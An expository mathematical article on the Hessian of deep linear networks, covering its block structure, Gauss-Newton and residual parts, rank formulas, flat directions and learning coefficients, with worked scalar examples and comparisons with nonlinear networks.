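# The Hessian of deep linear networks and the geometry of their training

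## What a deep linear network is and how its loss is measured

A deep linear network is a neural network with several layers and no activation functions, the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply between layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and passes the result on. An input vector $x$ therefore leaves the network as

$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x = Wx,$$

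where $W_k$ is the weight matrix of layer $k$ and the product $W$ is the end-to-end matrix. However many layers the network has, it computes a linear function, and a single matrix could do the same job. Training it is less simple. The error, viewed as a function of all the weights, is a polynomial of degree $2L$, and its surface has plateaus, saddle points and curved valleys of equally good solutions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, describes how that surface bends at each point. In a deep linear network it has an exact formula, which has made these networks a standard setting for studying how depth affects curvature and training.

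### Depth, widths and the squared loss

The depth $L$ is the number of weight matrices. Matrix $W_k$ has $d_k$ rows and $d_{k-1}$ columns, so $d_0$ is the number of inputs, $d_L$ is the number of outputs, and $d_1, \dots, d_{L-1}$ are the widths of the hidden layers. Papers count depth in different ways. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, counts hidden layers, which gives $L - 1$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, count layers of units, which gives $L + 1$. In both papers, a "three-layer" network has two weight matrices, so $L = 2$.

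Suppose the training data are $n$ pairs of input and desired output, stored as the columns of $X$ and $Y$. The squared loss is

$$\ell(W_1,\dots,W_L) = \frac{1}{2n}\,\lVert Y - W_L\cdots W_1 X\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The half is there to cancel the 2 that differentiation brings down. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, leave it out, as do Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, and their curvatures are twice as large as a result: one weight $w$ fitted to a number $m$ has curvature 1 under the loss $\tfrac12(m-w)^2$ and curvature 2 under $(m-w)^2$. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, also sum over the examples instead of averaging, so their curvatures are larger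 by a factor of $2n$. None of this moves a minimum or a saddle point, but it matters whenever two papers give a number for the same eigenvalue.

### From regression to factorising one matrix

Write $\Sigma_x = XX^T/n$ for the covariance of the inputs (taking them to have mean zero) and $\Sigma_{yx} = YX^T/n$ for the covariance between outputs and inputs. The data have full rank when $\Sigma_x$ is invertible, that is, when the training inputs span the whole input space. Ordinary least squares then has exactly one solution, $M = \Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_x^{-1}$, and completing the square turns the loss into

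$$\ell = \tfrac12\,\lVert (M - W_L\cdots W_1)\,\Sigma_x^{1/2}\rVert_F^2 + c .$$

The constant $c$ is the error that no linear function can remove. If the inputs are whitened, meaning rescaled so that $\Sigma_x$ is the identity matrix, the loss becomes

$$\ell = \tfrac12\,\lVert M - W_L\cdots W_1\rVert_F^2$$

up to that constant. The data have dropped out except for the target matrix $M$, and training the network amounts to factorising $M$ into $L$ matrices.

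Part of this reduction holds without whitening. Kamber and Parhi note that regression and factorisation of $M$ share all their global minima if the data have full rank and no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Without the width condition, some targets would be out of reach, because the rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any of its factors. When the inputs are whitened, the two losses differ only by a constant, so their Hessians coincide everywhere, not only at the shared minima. Otherwise, the Hessian of the regression loss also depends on the input covariance. For example, a single weight with inputs of variance $\sigma^2$ has the regression loss $\tfrac12\sigma^2(m-w)^2$, whose curvature is $\sigma^2$, compared with 1 for factorisation.

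A different reduction applies to unwhitened data, provided it is full-rank. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, absorb the inputs into the first weight matrix and a rotation into the last, which leaves a diagonal target. This invertible linear change of variables in weight space carries minima to minima and saddles to saddles. It preserves the number of positive, negative and zero Hessian eigenvalues, but not their sizes. Theorems about which kinds of critical point exist therefore require only full-rank data, but the change of variables does not extend a formula for the largest eigenvalue from whitened to unwhitened inputs.

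### The vocabulary of curvature

The following terms recur throughout the literature.

- The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as $M = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^T$, where the $u_\alpha$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the $v_\alpha$ are too, and the numbers $s_\alpha \ge 0$ are the singular values. Each term is a mode of strength $s_\alpha$, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0 has singular values 3 and 0 and rank 1.
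- The Kronecker product $A\otimes B$ replaces each entry $a_{ij}$ of $A$ with the block $a_{ij}B$, so that $(1\;\;2)\otimes B = (B\;\;2B)$. It appears in the Hessian because of the identity $\mathrm{vec}(AZB) = (B^T\otimes A)\,\mathrm{vec}(Z)$, in which vec stacks the columns of a matrix into one long vector.
- Gradient descent repeats the update $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla\ell(w)$ with a step size $\eta$. On the loss $w^2/2$ each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta$.
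- Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, $dw/dt = -\nabla\ell(w)$. On the same loss it gives $w(t) = w(0)e^{-t}$.
- The eigenvalues of the Hessian are curvatures. Where the slope is zero, a step of length $\varepsilon$ along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes the loss by about $\lambda\varepsilon^2/2$. The function $(3x^2-y^2)/2$ has curvatures 3 and −1.
- A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, as at $x=0$ for $x^2$, $-x^2$ and $x^3$ alike. It is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does.
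- A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. It is strict if the Hessian there has at least one negative eigenvalue, as $x^2-y^2$ has at the origin.
- A saddle point is non-strict if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so that the way down appears only at third order or higher. Achour and colleagues give the example $\sum_i w_i^3$ at the origin.

A point with zero curvature is not necessarily a saddle. Wendin and Altafini give the example of $x^4/4$, whose second derivative is zero at its global minimum, $x=0$. In deep linear networks with two or more layers, the Hessian also has at least one zero eigenvalue at every global minimum, and these minima are never isolated.

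### The scalar network, and why the loss is not convex

The smallest useful case has one input, one output and one unit in every hidden layer. Each weight matrix is then a single number, and the network is a product of $L$ numbers fitted to a number $m$:

$$\ell(w_1,\dots,w_L) = \tfrac12\,(m - w_1w_2\cdots w_L)^2 .$$

With $L=1$ the loss is a parabola. With $L=2$ it is zero along the hyperbola $w_1w_2=m$, which has two separate branches. When $m=1$, the points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have loss 0, but their midpoint $(0,0)$ has loss ½. Between any two points, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining its values there, so this loss is not convex. The origin is a saddle point, from which the loss initially falls along the line $w_1=w_2$ and rises along $w_1=-w_2$.

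The same argument applies to matrices. Reversing the signs of two layers leaves the product unchanged, but halfway between the old and new weights both layers are zero, so the network outputs zero. The non-convexity therefore comes from multiplying the weights together. The loss is convex in the end-to-end matrix. It is also convex in each $W_k$ when the other matrices are fixed, a property that Kawaguchi traces to Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik's 1989 work.

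A critical point of the loss may therefore have nothing to do with the function the network computes. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) calls a critical point "pure" if it reflects the geometry of the space of functions, and "spurious" if it exists only because of how the weights represent a function. In the scalar network, the weights $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ both compute the zero function. The gradient vanishes at $(0,0)$ but not at $(1,0)$, where increasing $w_2$ lowers the loss when $m=1$. Computing the zero function is therefore not enough to make the gradient vanish, and the origin is a spurious critical point.

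### Why researchers study a model with so little practical use

Deep linear networks are studied because depth is their only source of non-convexity, whereas ordinary networks also have nonlinear activations. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) asks whether depth alone creates bad local minima. Anyone who wants a linear function can solve for it directly, and *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) says that deep linear networks have few direct applications. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an introduction to that field and its links with deep learning, describes them as of limited use for general machine learning.

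Deep linear networks also resemble nonlinear ones in how they learn. Saxe and colleagues showed that a linear network's error can plateau for a long time and then drop quickly, as it does in simulations of nonlinear networks. They derived a formula for the learning curve of each mode and compared it with a simulated tanh network trained on 32 input patterns with a hierarchical structure. The formula approximated the nonlinear network reasonably well too. They added that the match probably depends on the problem, and one small synthetic task is weak evidence for a general resemblance.

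*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares solvable models of this kind to the harmonic oscillator, a simple system from which physicists draw intuition about complicated ones. It lists further features of deep learning that linear networks retain, including loss surfaces dominated by saddle points, abrupt transitions during training, oscillations under large steps, and a strong dependence of the final solution on the starting weights. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) shows that greater depth in these networks can steepen the power law by which the squared loss falls over training time, on tasks where the target has relatively large components along input directions of low variance.

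Simon and colleagues note that these solutions typically assume gradient flow, simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights. Wendin and Altafini add that the training equations lose their compact form when activation functions are restored, and that nobody yet knows whether insights about generalisation (performance on new data) carry over from linear networks to nonlinear ones. A theorem about a linear network can establish what depth can do by itself, but it takes experiments to find out whether the same effect dominates in a practical network.

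### Two senses of selecting a solution

Researchers often say that training "selects" one solution among many, and the phrase covers two quite different situations.

With full-rank data, and layers wide enough to reach $M$, every global minimum computes the same function and so makes the same predictions on new inputs, but the weights can differ. For any invertible matrix $P$, the pair $PW_1$ and $W_2P^{-1}$ has the same product as $W_1$ and $W_2$, so the global minima form one or more unbounded, connected continua. In the scalar network with $L=2$ and $m=1$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(100,\,0.01)$ both compute $f(x)=x$, but adding 0.01 to the second weight changes the product by 0.01 in the first case and by 1 in the second. Selection here means that training ends at one factorisation of $M$ rather than another, for instance one with balanced weights, in which all layers share the same nonzero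 singular values.

With too few data, the minima compute different functions. A standard example is matrix completion, the task of filling in a partly observed matrix. It is a special case of matrix sensing, which has the loss

$$\ell = \tfrac12\sum_i \big(\langle B_i,\, W_L\cdots W_1\rangle - y_i\big)^2 .$$

Each $B_i$ is a known measurement matrix, $y_i$ is the measured value, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the entrywise products. In matrix completion, each $B_i$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it picks out one observed entry. Suppose a 2×2 matrix has first row $(1, 2)$ and second row $(2, ?)$. Any number in the blank gives zero loss, but only 4 gives a matrix of rank 1. A network of depth 1 that starts from zero leaves the blank at 0, because the gradient for an unobserved entry is zero, and it ends with a matrix of rank 2. At depth 2, the blank is the product of a row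 of $W_2$ and a column of $W_1$, and training changes both to fit the observed entries. The network's prediction for the blank depends on its depth and starting weights.

When there are too few data to determine the function, the curvature at a minimum may or may not depend on which function the network computes. Mulayoff and Michaeli consider regression in which the training inputs span only part of the input space. Adding to $W_1$ any matrix that sends all the training inputs to zero then leaves the loss unchanged at every setting of the weights. Two minima that differ in this way therefore have the same Hessian even though they compute different functions, so in that setting the sharpness of a minimum, its largest Hessian eigenvalue, carries no information about generalisation. In matrix completion, no such change is possible if every row and every column contains an observed entry. Filling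 the blank in the 2×2 example with a million requires large factors, and a small change in one weight then changes the observed entries a lot.

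## The Hessian layer by layer and its flat directions

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so a network with 700 weights has a Hessian with 490,000 entries. Differentiating entry by entry hides the matrix's structure. It is easier to find how the loss curves along any one direction in weight space, changing all the layers at once, and then get the matrix from the result.

### The curvature along one direction

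Take whitened inputs, so that the loss is $\tfrac12\lVert W-M\rVert_F^2$, and write $E = W - M$ for the remaining error. Two abbreviations help. Let

$$A_k = W_L\cdots W_{k+1}, \qquad B_k = W_{k-1}\cdots W_1$$

be the products of the layers after and before layer $k$, with $A_L$ and $B_1$ equal to the identity. Then $W = A_kW_kB_k$ for every $k$.

Now move each layer from $W_k$ to $W_k + tV_k$, where the $V_k$ are fixed matrices and $t$ is a small number. Multiplying out the product gives $W + t\Delta + t^2Q$ plus higher powers of $t$, with

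$$\Delta = \sum_k A_kV_kB_k, \qquad Q = \sum_{k<l} A_lV_lC_{lk}V_kB_k .$$

Here $C_{lk} = W_{l-1}\cdots W_{k+1}$ is the product of the layers strictly between $k$ and $l$, or the identity if they are neighbours. The matrix $\Delta$ collects the terms in which one layer has changed, and $Q$ collects those in which two have. The loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\lVert E\rVert_F^2 + t\,\langle E,\Delta\rangle + t^2\left(\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2 + \langle E,Q\rangle\right) + \cdots$$

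The term in $t$ contains the gradient, which for layer $k$ is $A_k^TEB_k^T$. The second derivative is twice the coefficient of $t^2$:

$$\frac{d^2\ell}{dt^2} = \lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2 + 2\,\langle E,Q\rangle .$$

This formula determines the whole Hessian, because a symmetric matrix $H$ is fixed by the values of $v^THv$ for all directions $v$.

### The blocks

To get the matrix itself, stack the columns of each $V_k$ into a vector $v_k$. The Kronecker identity gives $\mathrm{vec}(A_kV_kB_k) = J_kv_k$ with $J_k = B_k^T\otimes A_k$. The squared length of $\sum_k J_kv_k$ contributes $J_k^TJ_l$ to the block for layers $k$ and $l$. The matrix $Q$ never changes the same layer twice, so it contributes nothing to the diagonal blocks, which are

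$$H_{kk} = B_kB_k^T\otimes A_k^TA_k .$$

The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of the eigenvalues of its factors. The curvature within layer $k$ is therefore large along directions that combine a strong signal from the earlier layers with strong amplification by the later ones. In a network with widths 10, 20, 20 and 5, the middle layer's Hessian block is the Kronecker product of two 20×20 matrices and has 400 rows, one for each weight.

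For two different layers with $l>k$, both terms contribute:

$$H_{lk} = B_lB_k^T\otimes A_l^TA_k \;+\; \left(C_{lk}\otimes A_l^TEB_k^T\right)P_k .$$

The matrix $P_k$ only reorders entries, turning $\mathrm{vec}(V_k)$ into $\mathrm{vec}(V_k^T)$. The block $H_{kl}$ is the transpose of $H_{lk}$.

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derive these blocks for inputs with any covariance $\Sigma_x$. The only changes are that $B_k\Sigma_xB_l^T$ replaces $B_kB_l^T$ and $E\Sigma_x$ replaces $E$. They remove the reordering by taking one of the two derivatives with respect to the transposed weight matrix. This permutes the columns but not the rows, which preserves the rank of the residual part but not its eigenvalues. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026), which computes Hessian eigenvalues at critical points of networks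 with one and two hidden layers, transposes the second weight matrix in both derivatives in the one-hidden-layer case. This applies the same permutation to rows and columns, which preserves the eigenvalues.

### Two parts, and where the labels enter

The Hessian is the sum of two matrices, one from each term of the second derivative. The term $\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2$ gives the Gauss-Newton part, which uses only first derivatives of the network's output. The term $2\langle E,Q\rangle$ gives the residual part, which is proportional to the remaining error. The Hessian of a nonlinear network splits the same way, and its residual part is the sum of the second derivatives of the outputs, each weighted by that output's error and averaged over the data. Singh and colleagues call the two parts the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian, and *Depth, Not Data* (2026) uses the same names.

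At given weights, the labels $Y$ (the desired outputs) affect the Hessian only through the residual part, where they appear in $E\Sigma_x = W\Sigma_x - \Sigma_{yx}$. Two datasets with the same inputs but different labels therefore give the same Gauss-Newton part at the same weights. The labels still affect that part indirectly, because training on different labels leads to different weights.

The Gauss-Newton part has no negative eigenvalues, because $\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2$ is a square. All negative curvature in a deep linear network therefore comes from the residual part. The diagonal blocks of the residual part are zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero, and unless it vanishes, it has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

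At depth 2, its eigenvalues are plus and minus the singular values of $E\Sigma_x$, each repeated $d_1$ times, together with zeros if the input and output widths differ. In Singh and colleagues' plot for a network with 15 hidden units and three output classes, the sorted eigenvalues form six plateaus of width 15.

The residual part vanishes when $W = M$, which is what "perfect fit" means here. The training error need not be zero, because any error left at the least-squares solution is uncorrelated with the inputs and drops out of $E\Sigma_x$. If a hidden layer is too narrow for the network to reach $M$, then $W$ differs from $M$ even at the global minimum, and the residual part remains.

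### The Hessian of the scalar network

In the scalar network, with product $p = w_1\cdots w_L$ and target $m$, every block is a single number. Let $p_i$ be the product of all the weights except $w_i$, and $p_{ij}$ the product of all except $w_i$ and $w_j$. Then

$$H_{ii} = p_i^2, \qquad H_{ij} = p_ip_j + (p-m)\,p_{ij}\quad (i\ne j).$$

At depth 2 this is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 2w_1w_2-m\\ 2w_1w_2-m & w_1^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

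At the origin, the diagonal entries are zero and the off-diagonal entries are $-m$, so the eigenvalues are $m$ and $-m$. When the two weights are equal, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are eigenvectors of both parts, so the two parts' curvatures add along each direction. For $m=1$, the curvatures are as follows.

| Weights | Direction | Gauss-Newton part | Residual part | Full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
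| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | (1, 1) | ½ | −¾ | −¼ |
| (½, ½) | (1, −1) | 0 | ¾ | ¾ |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Along this line, the curvature comes entirely from the residual term at the origin and entirely from the Gauss-Newton term at the perfect fit. The curvature along $(1,1)$ changes sign at $w_1=w_2=\sqrt{1/3}$.

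At depth 3 the off-diagonal entry for the first two weights is $2w_1w_2w_3^2 - mw_3$, and the other off-diagonal entries follow the same pattern. Every entry of the Hessian has at least one weight as a factor, so the whole Hessian is zero at the origin. The loss near the origin is $\tfrac12m^2 - mw_1w_2w_3$ plus a sixth-order term, so it can decrease only through the third-order term. The Hessian at the origin is also zero at every greater depth $L$, where the first non-constant term of the loss has order $L$. The origin is therefore a non-strict saddle, a type that has been classified in work from 2016 onwards.

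When a network of any depth fits perfectly, only the products $p_ip_j$ remain in the Hessian. The Hessian is then the outer product of the vector $(p_1,\dots,p_L)$ with itself, so for nonzero $m$ it has exactly one nonzero eigenvalue, $p_1^2+\cdots+p_L^2$, and $L-1$ zero eigenvalues. With $m=1$ and $L=2$, the nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at the weights $(1,1)$ and about 10,000 at $(100,\,0.01)$.

### A smaller matrix with the same eigenvalues

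The single nonzero eigenvalue is a special case of a general fact. Put the matrices $J_1,\dots,J_L$ side by side to form one wide matrix $J$, so that the Gauss-Newton part is $J^TJ$. If $J^TJv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda\neq0$, then $Jv$ is not zero, and multiplying both sides by $J$ gives $JJ^T(Jv) = \lambda(Jv)$. The argument also works in the other direction, so $J^TJ$ and $JJ^T$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The second matrix is a sum over layers,

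$$JJ^T = \sum_{k=1}^L B_k^TB_k\otimes A_kA_k^T .$$

Exchanging the two factors of every Kronecker product only reorders the coordinates, so the eigenvalues are also those of

$$\sum_{k=1}^L A_kA_k^T\otimes B_k^TB_k ,$$

which is the form that Singh and colleagues give for whitened inputs. For other inputs, the covariance $\Sigma_x$ multiplies the second factor on the right.

This layer-sum matrix has $d_0d_L$ rows, one for each entry of the end-to-end matrix, regardless of the number of hidden units. For widths 10, 20, 20 and 5, it is a 50×50 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as a 700×700 one. In the scalar network, it is the number $p_1^2+\cdots+p_L^2$. The layer-sum matrix also governs how the network's function changes during training, because the velocity of $\mathrm{vec}(W)$ under gradient flow is $-JJ^T\mathrm{vec}(E)$.

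The sum also explains why some eigenvalues repeat. Suppose the output is wider than the last hidden layer, and take a unit vector $u$ perpendicular to all the columns of $W_L$. Every $A_k$ with $k<L$ has $W_L$ as its leftmost factor, so $A_kA_k^Tu=0$, and only the last term of the sum acts on $u\otimes v$. That term multiplies $v$ by $B_L^TB_L$, so each nonzero eigenvalue of $B_L^TB_L$ appears at least $d_L-d_{L-1}$ times. Most nonlinear networks also end in a linear layer, so the argument also applies to them, and Singh and colleagues found the same repetition in a ReLU network.

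### How many directions are curved

The rank of the Hessian is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, and so the number of independent curved directions. Let $q$ be the smallest of all the widths, including input and output, and let $h$ be the total number of hidden units. Assume that the data have full rank and that $E$ and every weight matrix have the largest rank their shapes allow. Initial weight matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution have the largest possible rank with probability one. Under these assumptions, Singh and colleagues give the following ranks.

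| Matrix | Rank | Status | Widths 10, 20, 20, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton part | $q(d_0+d_L-q)$ | proved | 50 |
| Residual part | at most $2qh+2q\min(d_0,d_L)-Lq^2$ | bound proved, equality observed | 375 |
| Full Hessian | $2qh-Lq^2+q(d_0+d_L)$ | observed | 400 |

In the first formula, the rank of $J$ is the dimension of the space of possible first-order changes $\Delta$ in the end-to-end matrix. Changes to the first layer produce every matrix of the form $A_1V_1$, and changes to the last produce every matrix of the form $V_LB_L$. Under the rank assumption, these two families together span every change that the middle layers can produce. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the span is the whole space of $d_L\times d_0$ matrices, which has dimension 50 in the example. If one hidden layer had only 2 units, the rank would be $2(10+5-2)=26$, which is the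 dimension of the set of 5×10 matrices of rank 2.

For the residual part, the proof computes the exact rank of each layer's columns and adds these ranks up. In the example, the three layers contribute 100, 175 and 100. The sum is only an upper bound, since columns from different layers could overlap. They don't overlap at depth 2, and Singh and colleagues observed no overlap in deeper networks either but left the reason as an open question.

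Adding the two parts gives a proved bound of 425 on the full Hessian. The observed value is lower by $q^2=25$, because the ranges of the two parts overlap slightly. The number of flat directions at a generic start is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L}(d_{k-1}-q)(d_k-q),$$

which is the number of weights in a network whose widths have all been reduced by $q$. In the example, the reduced widths are 5, 15, 15 and 0, and the sum is $75+225+0=300$.

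Singh and colleagues checked the formulas by computing full Hessians in double precision and counting their nonzero singular values. They used the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, shrunk to 64 or fewer pixels to make this feasible, with several widths, depths and random initialisations. The predicted and measured ranks agreed exactly in every case. The agreement also held for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, once they reduced the number of outputs by one to account for the predicted probabilities summing to 1.

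The formulas imply that the curved fraction is small in wide networks. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs has 1,794,000 weights. The full formula gives 47,640 curved directions, or under 3 per cent. Doubling the hidden widths would roughly double the number of curved directions but quadruple the number of weights between hidden layers. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) derives rank bounds for linear convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across positions in an image, and reports that their rank also grows as the square root of the number of weights.

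At a perfect fit the residual part is zero, and the rank drops from 400 to 50. The drop happens only in the limit, because the extra eigenvalues shrink with the error but stay nonzero while the error has full rank. Singh and colleagues proved that the weight matrices keep their rank at all finite times under gradient flow, assuming square layers, balanced starting weights and inputs that average to zero within each class. Without those assumptions a weight matrix might lose rank, but the bounds would still hold, since lower-rank weights cannot increase the ranks of the two parts.

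### Where the flat directions come from

At a perfect fit, the flat directions are the weight changes for which $\Delta=0$. Most of them come from the symmetry that replaces $W_k$ by $PW_k$ and $W_{k+1}$ by $W_{k+1}P^{-1}$ for an invertible matrix $P$. When $P = I+tX$ with small $t$, the weights change to first order by $tV_k$ and $tV_{k+1}$, where $V_k = XW_k$ and $V_{k+1} = -W_{k+1}X$. The contributions of $V_k$ and $V_{k+1}$ to $\Delta$ are $A_kXB_{k+1}$ and $-A_kXB_{k+1}$, which cancel.

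The example has two hidden layers of 20 units, so the matrices $X$ have $400+400=800$ free entries, more than the network's 700 weights. When all three weight matrices have full rank, the choices of $X$ that leave every weight unchanged form a family of dimension 150. The remaining 650 dimensions match the $700-50=650$ flat directions, so the symmetry accounts for all the flat directions at these fits.

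Away from a critical point, the same symmetry exists but no longer gives flat directions. The loss is constant along the curve that the symmetry traces out, but the Hessian measures curvature along straight lines. In the scalar network with $m=1$ and weights $(½,½)$, the loss is constant along the hyperbola $w_1w_2=¼$, whose tangent at that point is $(1,-1)$, but the curvature in that direction is ¾. A straight step along the tangent reduces the product, which is already too small, so the loss increases.

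The 300 flat directions at a generic start therefore need a different explanation. When the output is the narrowest layer, one can write them down. Change a single layer $k$ by a matrix $V_k$ that satisfies

$$A_kV_k = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_kB_kE^T=0 .$$

Under the first condition, the later layers map whatever the change adds to the hidden units to zero. This makes $\Delta$ zero and removes every second-order term that pairs $V_k$ with a change in an earlier layer. The second condition removes the terms that pair $V_k$ with a change in a later layer. The first condition leaves $d_k-q$ output dimensions for $V_k$ and the second leaves $d_{k-1}-q$ input dimensions, so the layer has $(d_{k-1}-q)(d_k-q)$ flat directions. In this example, the construction gives 300 flat directions in total and lowers the proved upper bound on the rank from 425 to 400, the value the empirical formula predicts.

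These directions depend on the current error as well as on the weights. They reflect spare capacity in the hidden layers, and a network whose layers all have the same width has none of them at a generic start. For example, a network with three 10×10 layers has 300 weights, and the formula gives its Hessian a rank of 300 at a generic start, compared with 100 at a perfect fit.

### The volume of near-optimal weights

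The number of flat directions suggests how much room there is around a solution, but it does not settle the question. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure that room by the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ it behaves as

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{\theta-1}.$$

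The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $\theta$ is a whole number, usually 1 in simple cases. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by about $2^{-\lambda}$, so a small $\lambda$ means many nearby weights are almost as good. The name comes from Bayesian statistics, where $\lambda\log n$ is the leading penalty for complexity when fitting a model to $n$ examples.

If the loss curves upwards in all $N$ directions, the near-optimal weights fill an ellipsoid whose axes have lengths proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda = N/2$. Each curved direction contributes ½ to $\lambda$, while a direction in which the loss is exactly constant contributes nothing. Counting curved directions can fail when the second derivative in some direction is zero but the loss still rises at higher order. Lau and colleagues give the example $w_1^2w_2^4$. Its Hessian at the origin is zero,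 so the count gives $\lambda=0$, but the true value is ¼.

For deep linear networks an exact formula exists. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates the result she published in 2024 and extends it to networks with biases, which add ½ for every output. The formula takes the widths and the rank $\rho$ of the target, and gives the smallest learning coefficient among all perfect fits. When the narrowest layer has exactly $\rho$ units it reduces to

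$$\lambda = \tfrac12\,\rho\,(d_0+d_L-\rho),$$

which is half the rank of the Gauss-Newton part. In that case the Hessian gives the right exponent. With widths 10, 20, 20 and 5 and a target of rank 5, $\lambda$ is 25, whereas an ordinary statistical model with 700 parameters would have 350.

In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) found a short way to state the long general formula. They showed that $\lambda$ is always half the codimension of the set of perfect fits in weight space, where the codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set. For loss functions in general, half the codimension is only an upper bound. For example, the function $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero on two crossing lines, a set of codimension 1, and its coefficient of ¼ is below the bound of ½. The paper describes deep linear networks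 as "mildly singular" because they always attain the bound.

The Hessian goes wrong where the set of perfect fits crosses itself, which can happen when the target has lower rank than every layer allows. Take two 2×2 layers and the target $M=0$. The perfect fits are the pairs with $W_2W_1=0$, and three of the cases are:

| Perfect fit | Rank of the Hessian | Learning coefficient there |
|---|---|---|
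| $W_1$ invertible, $W_2=0$ | 4 | 2 |
| both of rank 1, with product zero | 3 | 3/2 |
| both zero | 0 | 3/2 |

In the first two cases the set is smooth near the given weights, and the coefficient is half the Hessian's rank. When both matrices are zero, the loss is of fourth order and the Hessian vanishes, but the coefficient is the same as for the rank-1 pairs. It cannot be larger, because there are rank-1 pairs arbitrarily close to zero and the coefficient at a limit of such pairs cannot exceed theirs. It cannot be smaller, because the formula gives 3/2 as the minimum over all perfect fits. The Hessian alone would suggest a far larger volume of good weights around this point than there is.

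Depth affects the learning coefficient $\lambda$ much less than it affects the number of weights. If every width is 10 and the target is zero, the formula of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi gives $\lambda=50$ at depth 1, 37.5 at depth 2 and 30 at depth 5. From depth 10 onwards, $\lambda$ stays at 27.5, although each further layer adds 100 weights. Wide hidden layers remove the effect of depth. With widths 10, 20, 20 and 5, Aoyagi's formula gives $\lambda=25$ whatever the rank of the target, the same as for a single 5×10 matrix.

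Because the exact values are available, researchers use deep linear networks to test numerical estimates of the learning coefficient, which come from randomly sampling weights near a solution. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several sampling methods at two kinds of perfect fit: special ones, where the coefficient is as small as possible, and generic ones, which are less degenerate. All the methods gave more variable estimates at the special fits. Estimates from the most common method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, were accurate at the generic fits but consistently too low at the special ones. The paper also cautions that linear networks may not show every form of degeneracy found in other models, which is consistent with Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's proof that their degeneracy is mild.

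### ReLU and tanh networks

The exact rank of the Hessian is less informative with nonlinear activations. Singh and colleagues found that many eigenvalues that are zero in a linear network become tiny but nonzero in a tanh network of the same shape, which inflates the rank. They therefore compared the linear formula with the numerical rank, which ignores eigenvalues below some reasonable threshold.

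Their main tests used MNIST images shrunk to 64 pixels and networks with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units. For tanh, ReLU and ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU), the sorted eigenvalues dropped to near zero close to the rank predicted for a linear network. They also rebuilt the ReLU network's Hessian using only as many leading eigenvectors as the linear formula predicts, with a relative error of 0.002 per cent. Results were similar with cross-entropy and with somewhat larger networks.

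The small error is weaker evidence than it looks, because many matrices can be reproduced well from the half of their eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Here the linear formula keeps slightly more than half, since it gives a rank of 1,440 with full-rank inputs and a network of this size has 2,720 weights. The position of the drop in the spectrum is a more specific test, but it too was measured on networks small enough for the complete Hessian to fit in memory.

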